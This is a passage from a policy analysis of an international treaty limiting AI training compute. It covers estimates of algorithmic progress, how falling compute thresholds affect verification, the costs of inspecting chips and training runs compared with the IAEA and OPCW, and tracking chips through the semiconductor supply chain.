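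The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and sources of improvement. The threefold figure uses data only up to 2023 and leaves out post-training, which has since become a much larger source of improvement. The estimates also use different methods, each with a weakness that can change the result several-fold.

The 2024 paper assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low, and Ho concedes that the objection is potentially devastating.

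Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score and modelled it like this:

C = k log F + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two families imply a fourfold or fivefold yearly fall. The third, Llama 3.1, implies a twentyfold fall because its k is lower, and if extra compute adds little capability, then better algorithms and data must account for more of the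 improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

MIRI used a simpler method. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it picked out the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier one and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a level falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a mean with subjective weights, which MIRI rounds to 60. Individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is a reason for caution about the method. Any model whose compute the database understates will look like a record-breaker, and a difference between two developers can look like progress over time. For example, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute.

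One critic argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the result depended largely on two compute-hungry models, Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B. MIRI reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16 and a mean of 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thinks the rate is an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but forecast a 13-fold fall for the same index over the year to September 2026, against MIRI's 20-fold. These forecasts make the median of 16 more credible than the mean of 60, which depends heavily on a few steep lines. Both figures describe only benchmark scores.

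Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They found that the least compute needed to reach a given score fell faster than the compute the average developer needed. Improvements that all developers shared cut the compute for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Among major developers, the compute of the smallest model that could reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or roughly 90-fold a year.

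The dangerous-capability requirement depends on whoever needs the least compute, so in principle it follows the record. But a particular violator may be far from the record. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. That gap is larger than a year of progress by most of the estimates above.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the capability chosen. In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* found that algorithmic gains look small when the performance target is easy, because early models can reach it with a bit more compute. When the target is hard, algorithms seem to account for almost all the improvement.

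### Reaching a known capability and reaching a new one

MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Unlike developers pursuing a new capability, those catching up have an existing model to copy. They know that the goal is achievable and may know how someone else reached it. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities and took 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but if nobody has trained above 10^25 FLOP, it doesn't give a developer with 10^25 FLOP anything better than the best existing model.

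Researchers disagree about how much better algorithms contribute to new capabilities. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model in their first period and the best in their last. Ho and colleagues credit software with much more. On their scale, the most capable models improve by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that models would still improve by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. Their data may be the better guide to recent years because it includes the models that set every capability record after October 2024. Those are all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last frontier model that Mertens and colleagues analyse, GPT-4.5, is not a reasoning model.

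As long as nobody has built superintelligence, a treaty to prevent it has to set its strict threshold by the rate for new capabilities. That rate is harder to measure than the catch-up rate and probably lower. MIRI mentions that it might not be lower if extra compute adds less and less at the frontier, because a better algorithm there could then be worth an enormous amount of compute.

The catch-up rate applies to dangerous abilities that models already have. It would also apply to superintelligence as soon as one developer had built it, since others could then copy the result. Barnett points out that a state that deleted the model could hardly prove it had destroyed every copy, since the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially speed up the development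 of a more dangerous one, so the catch-up rate could apply well before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Starting from a trained model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the trained model without having to repeat the training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to MIRI. Scher and colleagues' limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is 2% of that. Under the assumptions used earlier, 13 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. An actor who starts from an open model needs only enough compute for the remaining training, which may be a small fraction of what training from scratch would take.

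Nobody knows how much 10^23 FLOP of post-training could improve such a model. Epoch AI reports that the techniques behind early reasoning models raised scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Little public data exists on how much compute goes into post-training, so there is no reliable yearly rate. Anthropic has published a figure of threefold a year but calls it informal and gives no reasoning for it.

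Reasoning models also use more compute each time they run, which a limit on training doesn't cover. MIRI compares two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model uses more compute to run, because it produces far more text before answering. Some of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore offset by the extra compute needed to run the model.

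MIRI doesn't think running costs would hold back a malicious actor, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Its critic replied that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can manage, which are closer to what a treaty is about. Barnett adds that anyone using a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of run-time compute needs a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. Run-time compute therefore weakens a training limit most when a small cluster can supply enough of it to make a model dangerous.

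### A requirement of 10^26 FLOP after three years

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today, which would take about 12,900 H100s running for 90 days on the earlier assumptions. The table shows the requirement and the matching number of H100s at three constant rates of progress.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 4,300 H100s | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 1,400 H100s | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 480 H100s |
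| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 2,100 H100s | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 360 H100s | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 60 H100s |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 800 H100s | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 50 H100s | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, 3 H100s |

At all three rates, the facility falls below 10,000 H100s, Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point for detection, within three months. After three years at the 16-fold rate, the cluster is smaller than the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow to go unmonitored.

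If negotiators lowered the limit in step with the requirement, the multiplier for capable actors implies that their number would rise 1.7-fold to 3-fold a year at the slowest rate in the table, and 4-fold to 16-fold at the fastest. Hidden chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares better algorithms to an expansion of the hardware fleet, and by that reasoning 1,000 hidden H100s would do the work of 3,000 after a year of threefold algorithmic progress.

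The bottom row needs the most caution because MIRI's estimate covers catch-up over about two years and its forecast extends only one year further, so applying a 16-fold annual rate for three years is a long extrapolation. The row also describes how a capability might spread after someone has reached it, so the top two rows are better guides to a system that doesn't exist yet. Even those rows are very uncertain. Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year, compounded over three years, would put the requirement anywhere from 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP down to 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

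### Adding cheaper chips without counting gains twice

Chips improve much more slowly than algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing performance a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate, given earlier, is 1.49-fold. Over three years, these rates cut the cost of a FLOP by a factor of 2.2 or 3.3, whereas threefold annual algorithmic progress cuts the number of FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of 27.

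The next table applies both hardware rates to the earlier example, in which renting enough compute for 10^26 FLOP initially costs $100 million. It again assumes that rental prices fall as hardware performance per dollar rises.

| Yearly fall in FLOP | Cost after three years, same chip prices | With 1.3-fold hardware progress | With 1.49-fold hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $3.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.1 million |
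| 6-fold | $460,000 | $210,000 | $140,000 |
| 16-fold | $24,000 | $11,000 | $7,000 |

Multiplying the two rates is valid because the algorithmic estimates count FLOP, and a FLOP is the same operation on any chip. It would be a mistake with estimates based on prices, because prices also reflect hardware gains. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen fivefold to tenfold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. The study that found this fall got its threefold algorithmic rate by including only open models and dividing out the hardware gains.

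The H100 counts in the earlier table measure computing capacity, so they don't need adjusting for hardware improvements. An inspector can't use a rate of improvement per dollar to work out how much floor space or electricity newer chips would use. MIRI's 16-fold rate needs no further discount for reasoning or distillation, because its data already includes models that benefited from both.

### Whether the gains would continue under a limit

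All these estimates come from a period of rapid growth in compute. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If some of the measured algorithmic progress came from that growth, a treaty that stopped the growth would also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared a modern design for small language models with older ones, adding or removing innovations to see how much each reduced the compute needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates from other papers for better data and a few further techniques brought the total to about 76. By contrast, the threefold yearly rate implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

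They then trained models of several sizes and found that one innovation, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, saves more as compute grows. LSTMs are an older kind of network for processing text, and the Transformer is the design behind current language models. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023, they extrapolate that the switch to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of data cuts it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

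This contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which tested for the same effect statistically and judged it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence, but they stop at around 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating across about four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything, since capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

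Violators with small clusters may still have a lot to gain from better algorithms. The small runs in the experiments used at most a millionth of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, and a run at that limit would use nearly 80 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of thousands. The experiments are more relevant to future progress. Today's best Transformers seem to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM as developers scale them up, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at about twofold. A violator would start from today's methods, so past rates may overstate how much further the compute requirement will fall. Gundlach and colleagues expect that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

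Two publications from September 2026 suggest that progress would not stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a model that is tiny by current standards, so small training runs also benefit from algorithmic progress. The comparison measures only how well a model predicts text, not how well it carries out tasks.

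Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in training data. On what they call a naive interpretation, their result suggests that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Some of the best datasets are public, so a violator with a small cluster could use them as easily as a large company. But better data can still depend on large training runs when a stronger model has to write it.

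Finding new methods may require large runs even when using them doesn't. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would make tests above that size illegal, but people could still find methods that work at 10^24 FLOP, the scale at which a violator would probably want to use them.

This evidence suggests that the rate for new capabilities under an enforced limit is nearer threefold than 16-fold a year. AI systems that do research could raise that rate. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in compute if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point currently adds 9%, and they think this effect has been increasing.

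## The cost of monitoring declared chips and training runs

With threefold algorithmic progress a year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 within about four years to stay equally strict, so a monitoring system has to work well below its original threshold. Declared chips are the easiest to monitor, because inspectors know where they are and are allowed into the building. Guarding these chips costs roughly the same at any threshold, but checking that none of them took part in a forbidden run gets more expensive as the threshold falls. If inspectors do the checking by hand, each tenfold drop in the threshold means ten times as many inspections.

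### How inspectors check a known facility

Monitoring starts when the owner of a data centre declares its location and the chips it contains to an international registry. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the registry. Between visits, cameras record the racks, and monitors at the entrances check everything that goes in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry and physical counts as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of entrances within two. Nuclear arms treaties provide precedents for sharing access this way.

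These measures establish where the chips are. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a forbidden training run uses the same hardware as a permitted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices outside the chips that can provide some of the evidence: sensors that measure how much power the chips draw, and taps that copy the data passing between them. Inspectors could add some versions of both to existing chips. Power readings alone are easy to manipulate. A violator could slow a training run by 20% to make it look like inference, which is the running of a finished model, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state could accept that slowdown. Inspectors who briefly see the code of an approved job can record its power pattern and look for departures from it later.

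Inspectors can also restrict what the chips can do. The same paper favours dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips. Chips in a pod exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The outside connection is fast enough to deliver text from a finished model, but too slow for several pods to train one model together efficiently. This setup needs only modified networking equipment, cameras and inspections, and nobody has to reveal any code. The slow connection could also block legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

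In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for chips to record their own work. While a chip helps train a model, its memory holds part of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the chip, copies those weights to storage and computes a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact set of weights could produce. The firmware either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. Because the moments are random, the owner can't swap in innocent weights just beforehand.

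The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, its settings and intermediate copies of the weights. When inspectors find a hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to weights matching it. Inspectors check the transcript by repeating only part of the training, because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run. They do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Even an honest rerun would probably not match the original exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an owner can try to hide cheating within them.

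Inspectors combine the evidence through compute accounting. They add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with the total the chips could have done. The data centre passes if the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, so a violator must defeat several independent checks. These measures could start with fairly little preparation. The technical checks are less ready, and Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around them until researchers solve problems such as detecting code and data written to fool a rerun. They also consider only violations that use thousands of chips for several months, which is roughly 10^25 FLOP or more on the assumptions used earlier. A run on 129 chips is outside that scope, and it might involve only a few people, which leaves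 fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Costs per site, per chip and per run

The table groups these costs by what makes them grow. The last column assumes that the strict and monitored thresholds both fall tenfold and that every accelerator is already in the control regime.

| Work | What the cost depends on | Effect of a tenfold lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding buildings, running cameras, counting chips | Number of sites | None |
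| Logging and tamper-proof hardware | Number of chips | None |
| Approving and rerunning declared runs | Number of declared runs | Perhaps two to five times as many |
| Sampling chips for undeclared runs | World computing capacity divided by the capacity a forbidden run needs | Ten times as many inspections |

The hardware could be the most expensive item. Each 1% that logging and tamper-proofing add to the price of a $31,000 H100 adds about $6.3 billion to the cost of equipping 20.2 million chips. The parties pay this once, whether the limit is 10^27 or 10^24 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, and about another year to manufacture and install it. Shavit's snapshots also add a recurring delay, since all the other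 chips in a run may have to wait while one of them saves its weights.

Reviewing a declared run costs much the same whatever its size. Suppose a developer has falsified a tenth of the segments in a transcript. Inspectors who rerun 29 segments at random have a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the run used 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP. If the transcript has 1,000 segments, the rerun takes 2.9% of the original compute. That costs $29,000 for a run of 10^24 FLOP, at the earlier price of $1 million, and $290 for a run of 10^22 FLOP. Nearly all the expense of reviewing the smaller run would be staff time.

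Lowering the monitored threshold adds far more administrative work than computing. If run sizes follow Kumar and Manning's rule, each further tenfold drop in the threshold adds about as many runs as the last, but only a tenth as much compute to check.

### How many chips inspectors have to sample

Declared runs are only part of the problem, because an owner can declare its chips honestly and still use some of them for a run it hides. Suppose that a forbidden run uses n of the N chips in the control regime, that inspectors choose chips at random, and that they always recognise a chip that took part. One inspection misses the run with probability 1 − n/N, and s inspections all miss it with probability (1 − n/N)^s. The chance of catching the run is therefore

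P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^s

When n is a small part of N, solving this for s gives

s ≈ ln(1/(1 − P)) × N/n

For a 95% chance, the logarithm is about 3, so inspectors must check about 3N/n chips. The next table applies this to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, treating each as one H100. It also gives the yearly total from Shavit's formula and the number of inspectors needed if each checks 1,000 chips a year, as he assumes. The results are illustrative.

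| Forbidden run | Chips used for 90 days | Inspections per 90-day round | Inspections per year, by Shavit's formula | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 470 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | 4,700 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | 47,000 | 200,000 | 200 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 129 | 470,000 | 2 million | 2,000 |

Shavit's formula adds two details to the simple one:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm/T

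p is the target probability, H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips. H/(aT) is the number of chips in the run, or n in the simple formula. The term with the exponential is the chance that a chip in the run saves at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of Tm days, if it saves f snapshots a day on average. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95%. The factor Tm/T accounts for the several monitoring periods in which a long run has to avoid detection.

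The two calculations almost agree. A round of 4,700 inspections every 90 days comes to 19,000 a year, and the rest of Shavit's 20,000 makes up for chips that saved no snapshot by chance. His formula also shows that a violator gains little by using fewer chips for longer (Shavit puts the gain at less than 5%), since inspectors then get more chances to sample each chip.

Shavit's published estimate is for detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end would require 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors. Shavit compares this with the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021, and concludes that an agency of similar size could monitor runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. He assumes a stock with about one and a half times the capacity of the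 20.2 million chips used here, so his conclusion still holds at 10^25 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, the same method needs ten times as many inspectors.

A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation if the developer could still have stopped below the limit, so Shavit guarantees only that inspectors will catch runs that reach twice the limit. To catch a run as it reaches the limit, inspectors have to aim at runs half as large as the limit, which doubles every yearly figure in the table.

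If chips store logs of their work, inspectors can detect a forbidden run weeks after it happened. Without logs, they have to inspect a chip while it is working on the run, and the owner can switch it to something innocent when they arrive. If the logs went back a full year, one round of about 5,000 inspections a year, a quarter of the number in the table, would be enough to catch a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP with 95% probability. But by the time inspectors caught the run, the violator might have had the finished model for most of a year.

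Automation makes each check cheaper. If every chip sent its hashes to a trusted server, the server could check all 20.2 million chips instead of a sample. Shavit thinks this would deter most owners but not a determined state, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its security. Most such attacks visibly damage the chip, so inspectors would still have to examine chips by hand, and the same formula applies with n as the number of tampered chips. They could examine fewer chips only if they trusted the tamper-proof enclosures.

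The burden also grows when the threshold stays fixed, because it rises as a forbidden run takes up a smaller share of the world's computing capacity. Kumar and Manning used a forecast in which that capacity grows 2.25-fold a year. If the limit also had to fall threefold a year, the number of inspections would grow 6.75-fold annually, from 20,000 to about 6 million after three years. An agreement that capped chip production would avoid part of this growth.

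### What existing inspectorates spend

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2022, it had 858 safeguards staff and a regular safeguards budget of €152 million, plus €26 million from other funding, according to its own figures. The staff carried out 2,975 field verifications and spent 14,066 days in the field. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and checked over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The IAEA says its core group of inspectors numbers over 275, so about a third of the safeguards staff are inspectors.

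Dividing the 2022 regular budget by these figures gives rough averages of €51,000 per verification, €10,800 per day in the field, €117,000 per location and €550,000 per inspector. The average per inspector includes spending on analysts, laboratories, equipment and management. At €550,000 per inspector, the sampling in the earlier table would cost about €11 million a year for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, €110 million for 10^25 and €1.1 billion for 10^24. The €11 million estimate is unrealistically low, since an international agency needs offices and technical staff however few chips it samples. The €1.1 billion estimate is large for an inspectorate but small compared with what a leading AI developer spends on compute.

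It is uncertain whether an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. IAEA inspectors average about 51 days a year in the field, and a chip inspector with the same schedule would have to check about 20 chips per field day. That seems possible if owners take their servers to a central inspection site, which Shavit suggests as an option. An inspector could not check that many if every sampled chip were in a different building.

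Nuclear inspectors can also seal a container of uranium, and an intact seal shows that nobody has used what is inside. In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras. Seals and cameras would be less useful to chip inspectors, because a chip can take part in a forbidden run without leaving its rack. The IAEA's average costs therefore apply best to guarding and counting chips, and they probably understate the cost of finding out what the chips have done.

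The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer match in one respect, because it inspects private companies whose ordinary products could contribute to a weapon. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and provides for 210 industry inspections (OPCW, 2025). Dividing the verification budget by the number of industry inspections gives about €158,000 each, but the real cost is lower because that budget also pays for other work. Chemical inspectors check whether a plant matches its declaration, and converting a plant takes physical work that may leave traces. The owner of a data centre, however, can change what its chips are doing in minutes, so inspectors would learn much less from a visit without stored logs.

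The OPCW's budget also leaves out what national authorities spend. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) reports that the UK's authority collects information from about 350 organisations every year. An AI agreement with a low monitoring threshold would create similar work in every country with a moderately sized AI industry. Some declarations would also arrive late. The OPCW received declarations of relevant facilities or activities for 2023 from 88 states, 20 of which missed the deadline (OPCW, 2025).

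Neither agency's budget reliably grows with its workload. The OPCW conducted 241 industry inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its target for 2024 was 200, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and it plans to return to 241 only in 2027. In a statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (India, 2025), India welcomed the agency's efforts to keep its budget from growing and also urged it to restore the earlier number of inspections.

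The IAEA has faced similar pressure on its budget. Its regular safeguards budget was €142.9 million in 2019, when it carried out 2,953 verifications, and *Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026* (IAEA) lists about €172 million for safeguards. Even so, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and says technical improvements are expected to depend increasingly on voluntary funding. Some members also pay late. According to the EU, €124.2 million in contributions to the agency's whole regular budget was outstanding, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025.

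If a compute inspectorate's budget stayed fixed as the limit fell, it would be less likely to catch a violator. Suppose it can afford 4,700 inspections in each 90-day round, enough for a 95% chance of catching a run of 10^26 FLOP. With the same budget, the chance of catching a run at the new limit would drop to 26% if the limit fell to 10^25 FLOP, and to 3% if it fell to 10^24.

### Watching only large clusters or watching every chip

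An agreement can limit monitoring to clusters large enough for a forbidden training run. This is attractive at high thresholds under Shavit's scheme, because an owner with too few chips for such a run needs no inspection unless it might pool its chips with others. As the threshold falls, more clusters need monitoring. If all 20.2 million chips were in clusters just large enough to reach the threshold in 90 days, there would be about 1,600 clusters at 10^26 FLOP, 16,000 at 10^25 and 160,000 at 10^24. At the IAEA's average of €117,000 per location, monitoring them would cost about €180 million, €1.8 billion and €18 billion a year, respectively.

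Those are upper limits, and the real numbers would be much smaller. Colossus 2, a single site, holds the equivalent of about 7% of the 20.2 million chips. Still, each drop in the threshold brings in smaller sites that need their own cameras, declarations and first inspections.

Distributed training weakens the case for exempting small clusters from monitoring on the grounds that none could break the rules alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

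The alternative is to monitor every accelerator from the beginning. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would nearly do this by moving all but very small groups of chips into monitored facilities. Suppose the 20.2 million chips end up in 202 facilities of 100,000 each, with one inspector on site every day of the year. At the IAEA's average cost per field day, inspection would cost €3.9 million a year per facility, or about €800 million a year in total. This doesn't include moving the chips or fitting them with new hardware. Consolidation would be expensive and disruptive, but the parties would pay for most of it at the start.

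The same inspectors could also do the sampling. At 20 chips a day each, they could check about 1.4 million chips a year, which by Shavit's formula is enough for any threshold down to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The cost of this regime therefore hardly changes between 10^27 FLOP and that point. A separate sampling inspectorate is much cheaper at 10^26 FLOP, costing €11 million a year, but by 10^24 FLOP it costs more than permanent inspectors would. Negotiators who expect the threshold to fall that far within a few years have good reason to consolidate chips early. Governments may find the expense hard to justify if they expect the threshold to stay near 10^26 FLOP.

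Koopmanschap and Barten claim that a lower threshold makes monitoring known chips more expensive, because more actors can reach it, but not infeasible. The cost does rise this way when inspectors watch only clusters above the threshold. If they already watch every accelerator, new actors add little except more declared runs. Reviewing 1,000 extra runs a year would cost about €50 million at the IAEA's average cost per verification. The larger increase comes because inspectors must find a smaller forbidden run among the same amount of permitted work, and it would occur even if the number of actors stayed the same.

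### Where monitoring stops working as the threshold falls

The feasibility claim depends on being able to cut the power whenever monitoring leaves any doubt, a measure that works for any number of chips. It also assumes that inspectors can externally check older accelerators that lack built-in security, which Koopmanschap and Barten call an open question.

Methods that let the chips keep working depend much more on the threshold. Compute accounting requires a data centre's operator to explain enough of its work that the remainder could not contain a forbidden run. A facility with 100,000 H100s can perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, inspectors can leave up to 13% of that unexplained. At 10^25 the margin is 1.3%, and at 10^24 it is 0.13%. For a facility the size of Colossus 2, the margin at 10^24 would be less than 0.01%.

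Even precise power meters are unlikely to be that informative, because inspectors also have to know how efficiently each declared job should run. Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an unsolved problem. If the estimate is wrong by 1%, a developer in the 100,000-chip facility could hide a run of nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP by slightly overstating how much computing its permitted work needed. Records from individual chips would avoid this problem if inspectors could trust them.

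Restricting communication between pods stops working at a more definite point. A pod of 128 H100s would take about 25 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the restriction works against runs of that size. But the same pod can reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about 90 days without exchanging any training data with the outside. A pod would have to contain fewer than 32 chips to stay below 10^24 FLOP for a year. Smaller pods would make it harder for legitimate users to run large models, which need many closely connected chips.

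A lower limit also leaves less room for exemptions. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, partly because there is no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and partly to spare education and small research projects the expense. Exempting 0.1% of the world's chips would exempt about 20,000. If their owners pooled them all for 90 days, the chips could complete 10^26 FLOP but not 10^27. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, fewer than 129 chips worldwide could be exempt if the agreement had to prevent owners from reaching the limit by pooling them.

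More inspections also mean more false alarms. If one check in 10,000 wrongly suggested a violation, inspectors would raise two false alarms a year under a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 200 under a limit of 10^24. Each would suggest that a company, and possibly its government, had broken the treaty, and someone would have to investigate it before the parties could decide how to respond.

Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore right that an enforcer can control known chips at any threshold if it is willing to switch them off. With a limit near 10^24 FLOP, an owner with 100,000 chips might account for 99.8% of their work and still leave enough unexplained for a forbidden run. If inspectors couldn't tell which chips were responsible, they would have to either accept the risk or shut down the whole facility.

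## The cost of tracking chips from the factory onward

Inspectors can monitor or switch off only the chips they know about, and factories keep making more. At the current growth rate of chip sales, an agreement that ignored new chips would cover less than half of the world's AI computing power within about a year. Tracking new chips is cheap at first because so few factories make them. The cost then jumps when older factories can make chips good enough for a forbidden run, and again when hardware that people already own, including gaming computers, is good enough too.

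### The few companies that make AI chips

An AI accelerator starts as a silicon wafer. Lithography machines print circuits on it, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor and supplies it with data. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that no other company can match its scale or yield.

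Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with its five-nanometre generation of technology, probably at only two or three plants. They acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but still think monitoring existing production is quite feasible.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips. It recommends tracking chips from these plants onward instead of relying on finding data centres, partly because, when the paper appeared in 2024, over 80% of data-centre electricity went to computing other than AI. Most chips also end up in one country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

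A rough calculation suggests that inspecting chip plants would cost little compared with the chips they make. If 50 processor, memory and packaging plants each had two inspectors on site every day, the inspections would cost about €390 million a year at the IAEA's average of €10,800 per field day, whatever the compute threshold. Buying 20.2 million H100s would cost around $630 billion, so counting them at the plants would add less than 0.1% to their price. This estimate excludes the cost of tracking chips after they leave the plant.

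### Following a chip from wafer to data centre

Shavit proposes a chain of custody. Inspectors count wafers as they leave the fabrication plant, with continuous video of the key machines. Each company that receives the wafers or chips is responsible for them until it hands them on. When a chip reaches its buyer, an international directory records its serial number and owner, and the buyer must report any resale or damage.

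Shavit considers the steps after fabrication harder to secure because more companies can cut and package wafers than can print them. Koopmanschap and Barten treat packaging as one of the bottlenecks that make tracking possible, but they are describing only the advanced packaging that today's best accelerators need. The two views are compatible if Shavit means packaging in general. A chip that didn't need advanced packaging would pass through the less concentrated part of the industry.

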